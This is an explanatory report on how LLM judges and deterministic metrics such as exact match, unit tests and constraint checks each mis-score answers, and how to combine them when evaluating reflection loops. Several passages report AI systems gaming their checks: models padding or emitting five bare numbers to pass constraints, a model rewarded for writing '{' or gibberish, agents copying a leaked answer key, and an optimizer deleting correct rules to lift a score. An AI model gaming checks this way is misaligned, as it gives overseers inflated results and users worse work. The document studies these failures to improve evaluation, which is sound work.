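On the factual questions, the reference worked better than the source. This is partly because a correct answer usually repeats the reference, but the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers. On the summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of the article. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of the accurate sentences with the article alone and 70% with both. Kumar and colleagues think the judge compared the two summaries because that was easier than checking the article. Two good summaries of an article select different facts, so an accurate sentence can look unsupported because the reference left it out.

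An irrelevant source can also make the judge less accurate. In a test on question answering, Gemini made an average of 12.4 false complaints about each error-free answer when it had no source. The right source reduced this to 7.5, while a source for a different question raised it to 20.9. Gemini did nearly as well with only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, as with the whole source. It found 91% of the errors instead of 93% and made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut the false complaints by about a seventh.

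Seeing the question can mislead a judge that has no source to check against. Gemini flagged 54% of correct factual answers when it saw the question, but 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led Gemini to settle on its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain. If Kumar and colleagues are right, making a judge commit to an answer first could backfire on questions it can't answer correctly.

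A judge given the source may still not use it well. For long summaries, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The judges in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* were given the image and still tended to favor the more informative answer. A source also doesn't help against padding that is true. If a revision adds three accurate but useless sentences from the article, a judge that checks every claim against the article will find no errors and may still score the longer version higher.

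## What do deterministic metrics catch, and what do they get wrong?

Deterministic metrics catch wrong totals, failing programs and broken word limits, even when the answer sounds convincing. Most of their mistakes come from the rule or the answer key. They reject correct answers in an unexpected form and accept poor answers that happen to satisfy the rule.

The table groups common metrics by what the code checks, with an example of a mistake in each direction.

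| What the code checks | Example | Marks down a good answer | Passes a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Exact match | "45°" when the key has π/4 | A correct total reached by faulty working |
| Running code | Unit test | A correct function under a different name | A function that always returns 5050 |
| Stated constraints | IFEval | A valid list that the code expected to be longer | Five numbers and no explanation |
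| Structure and format | TEDS, file checks | A heading laid out by another convention | A well-formed file with false values |
| Overlap with a reference | Token overlap | A quotation without the boilerplate | A copied sentence with "not" added |
| Counts | Words, hedges | "Tenants may cancel" counted as a hedge | Doubt in a phrase missing from the list |

### Why tone rarely earns marks

Most fixed checks use only a small part of the answer, but an LLM judge receives all of it. For the bookshop problem, the code extracts the final number and compares it with 280. "It's definitely $295" and "I think it might be $295" both give 295, and both fail. A unit test runs a function, so the comments around it don't affect the result.

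Tone can still lower a score if the code extracts the answer crudely. Code that compares the entire reply with "280" rejects both "I'm certain it's 280" and "It's probably 280". *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by reporting both strict and loose accuracy. Strict accuracy applies the check to the reply as written. Loose accuracy also applies it after removing the first or last line and some formatting, so an opening such as "Sure, here's your summary" doesn't cause a failure.

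A hedge count does respond to tone, because it measures tone directly. The usual figure is a rate:

hedges per 100 words = 100 × hedges / words.

A 250-word draft with three hedges has 1.2 hedges per 100 words. If a revision has four hedges in 500 words, the rate falls to 0.8 even though the count rose. A team that wants to know whether a revision loop removed doubt therefore needs both the count and the rate, though neither measures whether the doubt was justified.

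### Overlap with a reference

Metrics that compare wording are the main exception, because longer answers can score higher. *Token recall* is the share of the reference's distinct tokens (here, words) that appear in the answer. Suppose the reference is "iron rusts because it reacts with oxygen and water", which has nine distinct words. The short answer "it reacts with oxygen" contains four of them, so its recall is 4/9, or 0.44. A rambling answer with 60 distinct words, including eight of the nine, scores 0.89.

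Token overlap, also called the Jaccard index, counts the extra words against the answer:

J = shared tokens / all distinct tokens in either text.

The short answer still scores 4/9, but the rambling one now scores 8/61, or 0.13.

The choice between recall and F1 can change how models compare on a benchmark. In *XDomainBench*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored answers to science questions by recall and by F1, which also accounts for the share of the answer's words that match the reference. On single-field questions with fixed answers, Mixtral 8x7B, a model from 2023, had a recall of 56.4%, and GPT-5.2 had 30.8%. Their F1 scores were almost identical, at 22.4% and 22.0%. Mixtral probably wrote longer answers, which matched more of the reference but also contained more words that didn't match. Gong, Wu and colleagues attribute the strong results of models like Mixtral to their architecture,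 but length may explain part of Mixtral's lead in recall.

Token overlap can also reject correct answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a contract-checking system in which an AI agent had to quote the text that broke a policy. The quotation passed if its overlap with a human reviewer's selection was at least 0.50. Agents often left out the boilerplate or shortened a long passage with an ellipsis. People considered these extracts correct, but the metric rejected them.

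Suppose a reviewer selects "Subject to the provisions of this Agreement and any schedule attached hereto, the initial term is thirty-six months", which has 17 distinct words, and the agent quotes only "the initial term is thirty-six months". All six of the agent's words match, but J = 6/17, or 0.35, so the quote fails. If the agent had copied the whole sentence and added 17 irrelevant words, it would have scored 17/34 and passed. Under this rule, quoting too much is safer than quoting precisely. Copying the sentence but inserting "not" before "thirty-six" would score 17/18, even though it reverses the meaning.

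### Correct answers in a different form

Exact match doesn't have this problem with reversed meanings, but it can reject an answer that is equivalent to the key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in maths. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and generated responses with several models. GPT-4o compared each final answer with the key, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93).

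They then tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from one of the stronger models. About 99% or more of the maths answers that the checkers accepted were correct. The table shows the checkers' true-positive rate, which is the share of correct answers they accepted.

| Checker | Four maths datasets, average | Hardest maths dataset | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 86% | 78% | 35% |
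| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's headline figure of 86% matches the average for Verl, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers can interpret mathematical notation and wrongly rejected about half as many answers. Writing more rules therefore reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. The rejected answers included 45° where the key had π/4, and a formula written out in full where the key used a shorter symbol for the same quantity. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct answers.

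These errors distort a comparison when they affect some systems more than others. Huang and colleagues found that the checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated answers. Suppose a new version of a system raises true accuracy from 70% to 72%, but the checker accepts 92% of its correct answers instead of 95%. Measured accuracy falls from 66.5% to 66.2% even though the system improved. A reflection loop could have the same effect if it changed how the model wrote its final answers.

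The rejections also matter in training. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rule-based rewards, it averaged 55.0% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when a small language model reviewed the answers the rules had rejected. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise reports that a strong model-based checker matters more in training when answers are harder to verify.

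But replacing rules with a model brings back the judge's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small checker, which made it more accurate on their test set. A model trained with it as the grader then learned to earn rewards by writing a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, both of which any sensible rule for comparing numbers would reject.

### Code that passes its tests

A unit test can accept correct programs written in different ways because it checks what a program does, but it can miss errors on inputs it doesn't test. For example, a function meant to sum the numbers from 1 to n could return 5050 for every input and still pass a test that only uses n = 100. A second test with n = 10 would reveal the error.

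Tests like these also leave out much of what makes code good. *SWE-IF* (2025) adds automatic pass-or-fail checks for instructions about style, documentation, error handling and library use, but these checks share the limits of other rules. For example, it is easier to check automatically that every function has a description than to check whether the descriptions are useful.

### Following the rule and missing the task

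Constraint checks such as those in IFEval are easy to write, but a model can easily satisfy them without doing the task. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, and a short Python function tests for each. IFBench, a harder benchmark from Pyatkin and colleagues, adds 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

One simple score is the number of constraints met divided by the number stated. A reply that meets three of four constraints scores 0.75, but a benchmark that requires all of them would give it 0. Neither score depends on whether the reply answers the user's question.

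Pyatkin and colleagues show how training on constraint checks can go wrong. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted sections. After the training, a model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and did not answer the problem.

The problem extends beyond small models in training. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question with and without the constraint that the response include exactly five numbers. Without the constraint, the model wrote a full explanation that three LLM judges scored 9.33 out of 10 on average. With it, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The judges scored that answer 2.00 on average, but the constraint check gave it full credit.

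Training models on deterministic checks can raise their scores on those checks while lowering the judged quality of their responses. Yoon and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five setups. On average, the share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models met rose from 27% to 45%, while an LLM judge's rating of response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Pyatkin and colleagues found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model, whose IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 while its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

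The judges' scores may overstate the damage. Yoon and colleagues had the judge rate each response against the request alone, so responses also lost marks for awkwardness that the constraints made unavoidable. The smallest model's answers also shrank from 485 tokens to 152, and a judge that favors length would penalize that. But responses such as the five numbers and the repeated keywords show that much of the loss was real. When developers train on a constraint check, its scores can therefore become inflated too.

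Checking more of the task seems to help. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models write documents from a structured outline and combined checkable constraints with requirements that an LLM judge assessed. They report that models trained this way gamed the constraints much less than models trained on Pyatkin and colleagues' set.

Constraint checks also reject good responses. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, had people review 100 of its automatic verdicts. They agreed with all 53 passes but overturned 8 of the 47 failures. In five of these eight cases, the response was a correctly formatted list, but the code required more items than the model had produced. In another, the code's list of connecting words left out valid forms. The paper estimates that fixing these faults would raise most models' scores by only 1 or 2 points. With only 53 passes reviewed,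 the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 5% or 6%.

A few tests in IFEval were impossible to pass. According to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), one prompt required the "#" character at least four times, but the code could count only letters. Another required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using commas. Faults like these lower every system's score by about the same amount, so they do little to distort comparisons. The CAPITU errors distort comparisons more, because they affect only systems that write short lists or use the missing words.

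### Conventions, labels and leaks

Structure scores compare an answer with one particular way of presenting the content. Section headings lowered TEDS in Kim's experiment, and the company tables also put currency symbols in their own columns. A model that writes "$120" in one cell may lose marks for a layout that many readers would prefer. GriTS, another metric, compares tables as grids of cells instead of trees, but it still needs a reference table that follows somebody's conventions.

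Format errors can also invalidate the whole score. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a new prompt led an agent to return its findings as a list instead of the single object the scoring code required. The findings were correct, but the code crashed. Depending on how the evaluation handled the crash, the run either stopped or recorded a pass rate of 0%.

Wrong labels are harder to notice because the code works as intended. The same system converted reviewers' comments into yes-or-no labels and recorded "no violation" whenever a particular string was missing. When one contract lacked required tax clauses, the agent correctly flagged the omission but was marked wrong because the label was "no violation". The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

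A leaked answer key can raise scores. On one set of 47 contract cases, agents that could read the key scored 100%, compared with 68.1% in a clean run. Deterministic metrics don't prevent this, since exact match also gives full marks for a copied answer.

### Judge rankings and concrete measures

Despite these faults, benchmarks with answer keys can agree closely with one another. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared how four benchmarks ranked eight leading models. HELM and LiveBench score answers against known correct ones, Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena uses human votes.

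| Benchmarks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The judge's ranking was closer to the voters' than to either ranking based on correct answers. But with only eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The benchmarks also contain different questions. A low correlation shows that the judge's ranking is a poor substitute for a test of correctness, but it doesn't prove that the judge made mistakes.

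In a more direct experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered one model's answers to the Arena-Hard questions and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A deterministic check on the altered fact would have failed the false version and passed the sarcastic one. GPT-4o mini is a small model, and the compressed answers may have lost useful explanation, even though the rewriting prompt forbade removing factual claims. Still, it is hard to defend penalizing sarcasm seven times as much as an important error.

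Training can move judge scores and deterministic metrics in opposite directions. Feuer and colleagues tested models before and after a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers. One model's score from the Arena-Hard judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, so the training had some real benefits. A developer who looked only at the judge's score would have missed the loss of knowledge.

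### Why the two instruments complement each other

LLM judges that score without a reference answer err mostly because of plausible wording, while deterministic metrics err mostly because of problems with their rule or answer key. The two will therefore seldom be wrong about the same answer.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. A judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. A rule-based check accepts 86% of the correct answers, as the Verl checker does, and 1% of the wrong ones. If the two methods' errors are independent, the expected results are as follows.

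| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 46.4 correct, 0.1 wrong | 5.2 correct, 0.3 wrong |
| Check rejects | 7.6 correct, 11.9 wrong | 0.8 correct, 27.7 wrong |

The check and the judge disagree on about 25 answers. A person who reads those 25 will find nearly all the mistakes either made, because both are wrong on only about one answer in 100. When the check accepts an answer and the judge rejects it, the judge is almost always wrong. In the opposite case, either could be wrong. Adding a second judge would reveal far fewer mistakes, because judges share many of them, as those on Kohli's panel did.

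With constraint checks, the pattern can reverse. DeepSeek's five numbers passed the check, but the judges correctly failed them. The check tested only part of what the user had asked for, so passing it was weak evidence that the response as a whole was good.

Agreement between a deterministic metric and an LLM judge is also informative, provided they don't share a bias. When Gong and colleagues increased the number of scientific fields combined in a question from one to four, average token recall fell from 31.3% to 21.9%, and an LLM judge's estimate of accuracy fell from 37.1% to 26.8%. This is good evidence that the questions became harder for the models, although shorter answers could also have lowered both scores, since recall and some judges reward length. F1, which penalizes extra words, is a better test of that possibility. It also fell, from 19.8% to 5.6% for the large models on questions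 with fixed answers.

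## How should judge scores and deterministic metrics be used together?

Teams should report judge scores and deterministic metrics separately, and a change that fails a deterministic check should be blocked even if the judge scores it higher. They should also set aside some tasks that are not used to improve the system. On advice, essays and other open-ended work, code can check only part of the answer, so people still have to grade a sample.

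There are four common ways to use a judge and a deterministic metric together, and a team can combine them.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | The team reports both scores for every version | Somebody has to decide what to do when they disagree |
| Routing | Code scores what it can check, and the judge scores the rest | The judge's part can still inflate |
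| Veto | A change has to pass the fixed checks, whatever the judge's score | Faults outside the checks get through |
| Hidden audit | The team runs a check that plays no part in the loop | It finds a problem only afterwards |

### Why an average hides the disagreement

Averaging the judge's score with a deterministic metric such as accuracy gives a single number to track, but that number can stay the same while the system gets worse. Suppose the judge's average score rises from 7.0 to 7.6 out of 10 while accuracy falls from 62% to 56%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined average is (0.70 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.66 before the change and (0.76 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.66 after it, although the system now gets six more answers in every hundred wrong.

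The weights also determine how many correct answers one judge point can offset. With equal weights, an extra point from the judge makes up for ten fewer correct answers per hundred. Giving accuracy three times the weight lowers that to about three, but a loop that optimizes the average can still gain by raising only the judge's score.

Benchmarks that rely on judges alone have a similar problem. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports that many widely used judges don't follow their assigned scoring scheme. One of its tests measures how well a judge's scores on the separate criteria account for its overall verdicts. Converting the verdicts into a single ranking hides the problem, because the ranking looks tidy whether or not the judge followed the scheme.

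### Splitting the criteria between code and judge

*Your mental model for AI testing*, from Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, splits checks between code and an LLM judge in its example of an app that generates a motto and a color palette. Code checks that the output is in the right data format, the color codes are valid, no text is empty and the motto has six words or fewer. The judge decides whether the motto and palette suit the brand and its audience. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of judges that check whether outputs follow instructions, recommends the same split. It also found that a judge can give a stable verdict while its reasoning changes, so consistent verdicts are a poor reason to use a judge for a criterion that code can check.

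Some criteria need to be split between code and the judge. For "Explain the refund policy in under 200 words", code can check the word count but can't assess the explanation, so the judge should score that part. Code alone would pass a five-word reply, and the judge alone may pass a persuasive reply of 240 words.

Using deterministic metrics for some criteria doesn't prevent bias in the judge's scores for the rest. A judge asked to score only clarity still receives the whole answer, so the answer's length or tone can affect the score.

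### Wahi's acceptance rule

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes a system that rewrites an AI agent's prompt and uses fixed checks as a veto. Let S be the current prompt, p a proposed patch and S ⊕ p the patched prompt. The system applies the patch only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

M(p) is 1 if the patch passes four fixed checks. The patch may add at most one example and normally make at most two edits to the instructions. It must not include instructions for the agent to read files, browse or run commands. The patched prompt must still load properly and specify the same output format. T(p) is 1 if a model reviewer approves the patch after considering, among other things, whether it would help on new cases or only fits the old ones. R is the pass rate on the training cases. The reviewer can't overrule a failed check, and a patch that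 lowers the pass rate is rejected even if the reviewer approves it.

This order also saves money, because the fixed checks cost almost nothing. In the one run that Wahi measured in full, running the test cases used about 45 million tokens, while the models that diagnosed failures, wrote the patch and reviewed it used about 15,000.

Over about fifty iterations on ten sets of test cases, the system logged 13 rejections or reversions.

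| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a test case that should be impossible | 1 |

The six drops in the pass rate are the best evidence for the rule. The model reviewer had approved all six patches, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The two rejections for too many examples are weaker evidence, because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one. The placeholder probably shouldn't count, since the automatic selection promoted that prompt and only a person caught it. There was no comparison run without the rule, so the log records how often the rule intervened but not how much it improved the final prompts.

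The rule leaves a large gap, because R isn't always a deterministic metric. On two of the ten sets, the agent's answers are free-form and an LLM judge decides which ones pass. On the compliance sets, a judge also grades the agent's reasoning. The keyword-filled preamble described earlier would easily have met the condition on R. The patch that deleted correct tax rules would also have met it, because the labels were wrong. The model reviewer would have been the only remaining check on either change.

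Wahi lists some faults in the judge as unsolved. In one contract, a clause contained a prohibited 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the 36-month term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon. No fixed check in the system corrects that kind of mistake. Retries are another risk, because the optimizer gets up to three attempts and keeps the reviewer's earlier objections. A patch that succeeds on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better suited to that reviewer.

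### A gate against worthless edits

In *Local-First RSI*, Wang and Kong (2026) directly compared a fixed gate with an LLM judge. Their November experiment, which ran entirely on one laptop, used each to decide which edits to keep in the prompt of a small model that compressed texts. The fixed gate used code to score each compressed text from 0 to 2 based on how many required markers and rules survived, and it kept an edit only if the improvement passed a significance test. The judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, scored the compressed texts from 0 to 10.

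They gave both gates one edit that really helped and several decoys written to please a judge. The first run went as follows.

| Edit | Change in fixed score | Change in judge's score | Fixed gate keeps it | Judge keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | +1.07 | −0.07 | Yes | No |
| Flattering phrases | +0.13 | +3.00 | No | Yes |
| Words from the grading criteria | −0.20 | +2.27 | No | Yes |
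| Showy formatting | 0.00 | +2.73 | No | Yes |

Over three runs, the fixed gate kept none of the 11 decoys, while the judge kept 8 and never kept the real improvement. In the third run, Wang and Kong added a decoy that asked for exhaustive 400-word summaries and another that praised its own work, but the judge's verdict on both was inconclusive.

The experiment was small. Its 11 decoys were repeats of only five kinds, and the real improvement was the same edit each time. The judge was a 32B model compressed to fit on a laptop, which is far weaker than the best judges of late 2026. The flattering edit may even have helped slightly, though its gain was within the noise.

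The comparison also favored the fixed gate, because the gate used the same score that defined which edits were worthless. Every decoy targeted the judge rather than the code. An edit that made the model list every required marker without connecting the ideas might have passed the gate. The result is good evidence that flattery can fool a weak judge, but it doesn't show how hard the fixed gate would be to game.

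A gate can also be too strict. Earlier versions of this gate went 30 rounds without accepting an edit. The score was too coarse, and the test pooled easy and hard texts, so differences between texts hid the effect of each edit. Wang and Kong switched to a finer score and compared results on the same text before and after each edit. The loop then accepted 20 edits over nine runs. Seven of those runs ended with scores between 1.6 and 2.0, compared with 0.65 for the original prompt.

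### Keeping a check out of the loop

A system can learn to satisfy any check that decides which changes are kept, including a deterministic one. A hidden check avoids this because its results are never used to change the system. For example, Zhou's exact-match audit exposed score inflation in a model trained on its own verdicts.

Wahi hides test cases instead of a separate metric. Before the loop starts, the system splits the cases into training and held-out cases. The models that write and review patches never see the held-out cases, and the system records only the overall pass rate on them. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the one result in the paper that supports a claim about new cases. But the held-out gain amounts to only two more cases passing, which is very little evidence.

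An LLM judge also decided which answers passed in that set. Held-out cases can show that a prompt is overfitted to its training cases, but they can't reveal a bias that the judge applies to every case. The audit needs a different scoring method as well as different cases to find that kind of bias.

A test case with a wrong expected answer can reveal a leaked answer key. One of Wahi's contract cases mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary period as a serious violation. No honest analysis would give that answer, but agents that had found the key gave it. The paper now recommends planting such a case in each set and investigating any perfect score.

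A hidden check loses its value if the team uses it to choose between versions. After ten attempts, the best hidden score is partly due to luck, for the reason Hu and Tang described. Wang and Kong looked at their held-out results once per experiment.

### A test of a reflection loop on 200 tasks

In a hypothetical test, a team has 200 questions with known answers and scores each final answer by exact match. A reference-free judge also scores each full answer from 1 to 10, in a fresh conversation and with the version hidden.

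The team compares the first drafts with two kinds of revision. In the reflection loop, the model receives a critique before it revises. In the control, it receives only an instruction to improve the answer, for the same number of rounds. Without the control, the team couldn't tell whether an effect came from the critiques or from rewriting alone.

| | First drafts | Revised without critique | Revised with critique |
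|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean score | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Words per answer | 220 | 305 | 319 |
| Hedges per answer | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Answers fixed | – | 11 | 14 |
| Answers broken | – | 10 | 12 |
| Correct answers | 120 | 121 | 122 |

The judge's mean score rises by 0.6 points with the loop, and the answers get 45% longer. Most of the rise also appears in the control, so the critiques account for only about 0.1 points. The hedge counts show that the loop removed few hedges, so the hedge rate fell mainly because the answers got longer.

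Accuracy rises by one point, from 60% to 61%. To see whether that could be chance, the team can use a sign test, which considers only the 26 answers that changed between right and wrong. If the loop were equally likely to fix an answer and to break one, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 12 would be

p = 2 × [C(26,14) + C(26,15) + … + C(26,26)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.85,

where C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 26 answers. A result like this is what we would expect from a loop that does nothing for accuracy.

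The loop may still have an effect. The 95% margin of error is about 5 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 6. With 26 changed answers, the loop would have had to fix 19 and break 7 to reach p < 0.05. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 5,000 questions if answers changed at the same rate. The margin would have been nearly 10 points if the team had treated the two versions as separate samples instead of comparing the same questions before and after.

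The team can also break down the judge's scores by what happened to each answer.

| Exact match before and after | Answers | Change in judge's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 14 | +1.5 |
| Right, then wrong | 12 | −0.1 |
| Right both times | 108 | +0.5 |
| Wrong both times | 66 | +0.7 |
| All | 200 | +0.6 |

About 0.5 of the 0.6-point increase comes from answers whose correctness didn't change. The 12 newly wrong answers lost almost no points, and the 66 that stayed wrong gained more than the 108 that stayed right. If the judge's score is supposed to measure correctness, nearly all of the increase is inflation.

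If the score is supposed to measure usefulness, some of the increase may be deserved, because a revision can make a correct answer easier to follow. People have to judge how much of it is. The team could draw 40 pairs from the 108 answers that were right both times, show the two versions in random order without saying which is the revision, and ask graders which one a user would rather have. If they prefer the revision in 23 pairs, the result is too close to an even split to mean much, but 32 would show a clear preference. Since people also tend to favor longer answers, the graders should mark any added passage that a user wouldn't need.

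The pass rate didn't fall, so this loop meets the last condition of Wahi's rule, but it would fail the gate that Wang and Kong used, which requires a significant improvement. A rule that only forbids a decline is lenient, because with 26 changed answers, a change with no real effect would meet it about 58% of the time. That may be acceptable for a change that has no drawbacks, but this loop makes every answer 45% longer.

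### Reading the two scores together

"Rises" in this table means a rise larger than the margin of error.

| Judge's score | Fixed check | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The answers improved, though the judge may overstate by how much | Confirm the gain on hidden tasks |
| Rises | Doesn't rise | Score inflation, or an improvement that the check doesn't measure | Have people compare a sample without knowing which is new |
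| Doesn't rise | Rises | The judge missed the corrections, or the answers satisfy the rule but have become worse | Read the answers that newly pass |
| Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | No sign of improvement, or too few tasks to detect one | Keep the cheaper version |

If a deterministic metric clearly falls while the judge's score rises, that is stronger evidence of inflation than if the metric stays flat. The team should still read some of the failures, because a change in answer format alone can cause them.

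The deterministic metric should test the main purpose of the task. If it counts only words or keywords, that count and the judge score could both rise because the answers became longer.

### Tasks that code can only partly check

No fixed check can establish that a blog post about Hawaii is engaging, but code can confirm that the post is within its word limit, that its links work and that every quotation appears in the source. These checks are useful as vetoes. A post with an invented quotation should fail even if the judge gives it a high score, but a post that passes every check may still be bad.

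For the rest, people can measure how often the judge is wrong and correct its pass rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the pass rate, p, gives an estimate of the true share of acceptable answers:

true share = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

People have to grade a sample from each version to estimate its two rates. In the earlier worked example, reflection raised the pass rate from 66% to 81% while the true share stayed at 60%. With the first drafts' rates (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30), the formula correctly gives 60% for the drafts. If the team uses those rates for the revisions too, it gets 0.51/0.60, or 85%, so the correction makes the false gain larger. With the revisions' own rates (0.95 and 0.60), the answer is again 60%.

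The sample can't be tiny. If people find 50 unacceptable answers among the revisions and the judge accepted 30 of them, uncertainty about the false-positive rate alone gives the corrected share a margin of error of about 15 points. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, reports more encouraging results with a regression that uses human-labeled data to correct judges. With five labeled datasets, its largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best 14-model panel. However, many teams don't label even one whole dataset.

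A set of known failures can also serve as a fixed test of the judge instead of the answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, used one. Its 21 LLM judges check for problems with safety, tone, teaching value and structure. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The team chose a suitable model for each judge, softened the rubrics and flagged an output only if it failed all of several repeated runs. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and all 21 judges caught every case in a synthetic set of severe failures.

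That set would show when a judge had stopped catching severe failures, but not when it had begun to miss moderate faults, which softer rubrics make more likely. A team worried about score inflation has the opposite problem to MagicSchool's, because the team's judge accepts too much. The team could build a set of long, confident answers that each contain one serious error and require the judge to reject them. It would also need to add new examples as the style of the loop's output changed.

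### Google's guidance on auditing judges

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports on guidance that Google issued in October 2026. It has three parts:

- Have the judge score the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa.
- Use several judges. Separate judges can each score one criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the mark for accuracy, and at least two different models should assess the same output.

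Correcting for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, is particularly useful for finding a lenient judge. If experts accept 90 of 100 answers and a judge accepts all 100, they agree 90% of the time. Kappa is still zero, because a judge could reach the same agreement by accepting every answer without reading it.

The other two steps are less likely to expose a bias towards long or confident answers. A judge that always rewards length will give stable scores, and two judges with the same preference will agree. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, a sensible addition to Google's advice.

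As Lagonsin describes it, the guidance doesn't include a fixed check on the answers, although Google's Chrome documentation recommends one for anything code can verify. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* also advises revising a judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match human ones, then testing the judge on new inputs. For a reflection loop, those inputs should include revised answers, because a judge that agrees with people about first drafts may still score revisions too generously.
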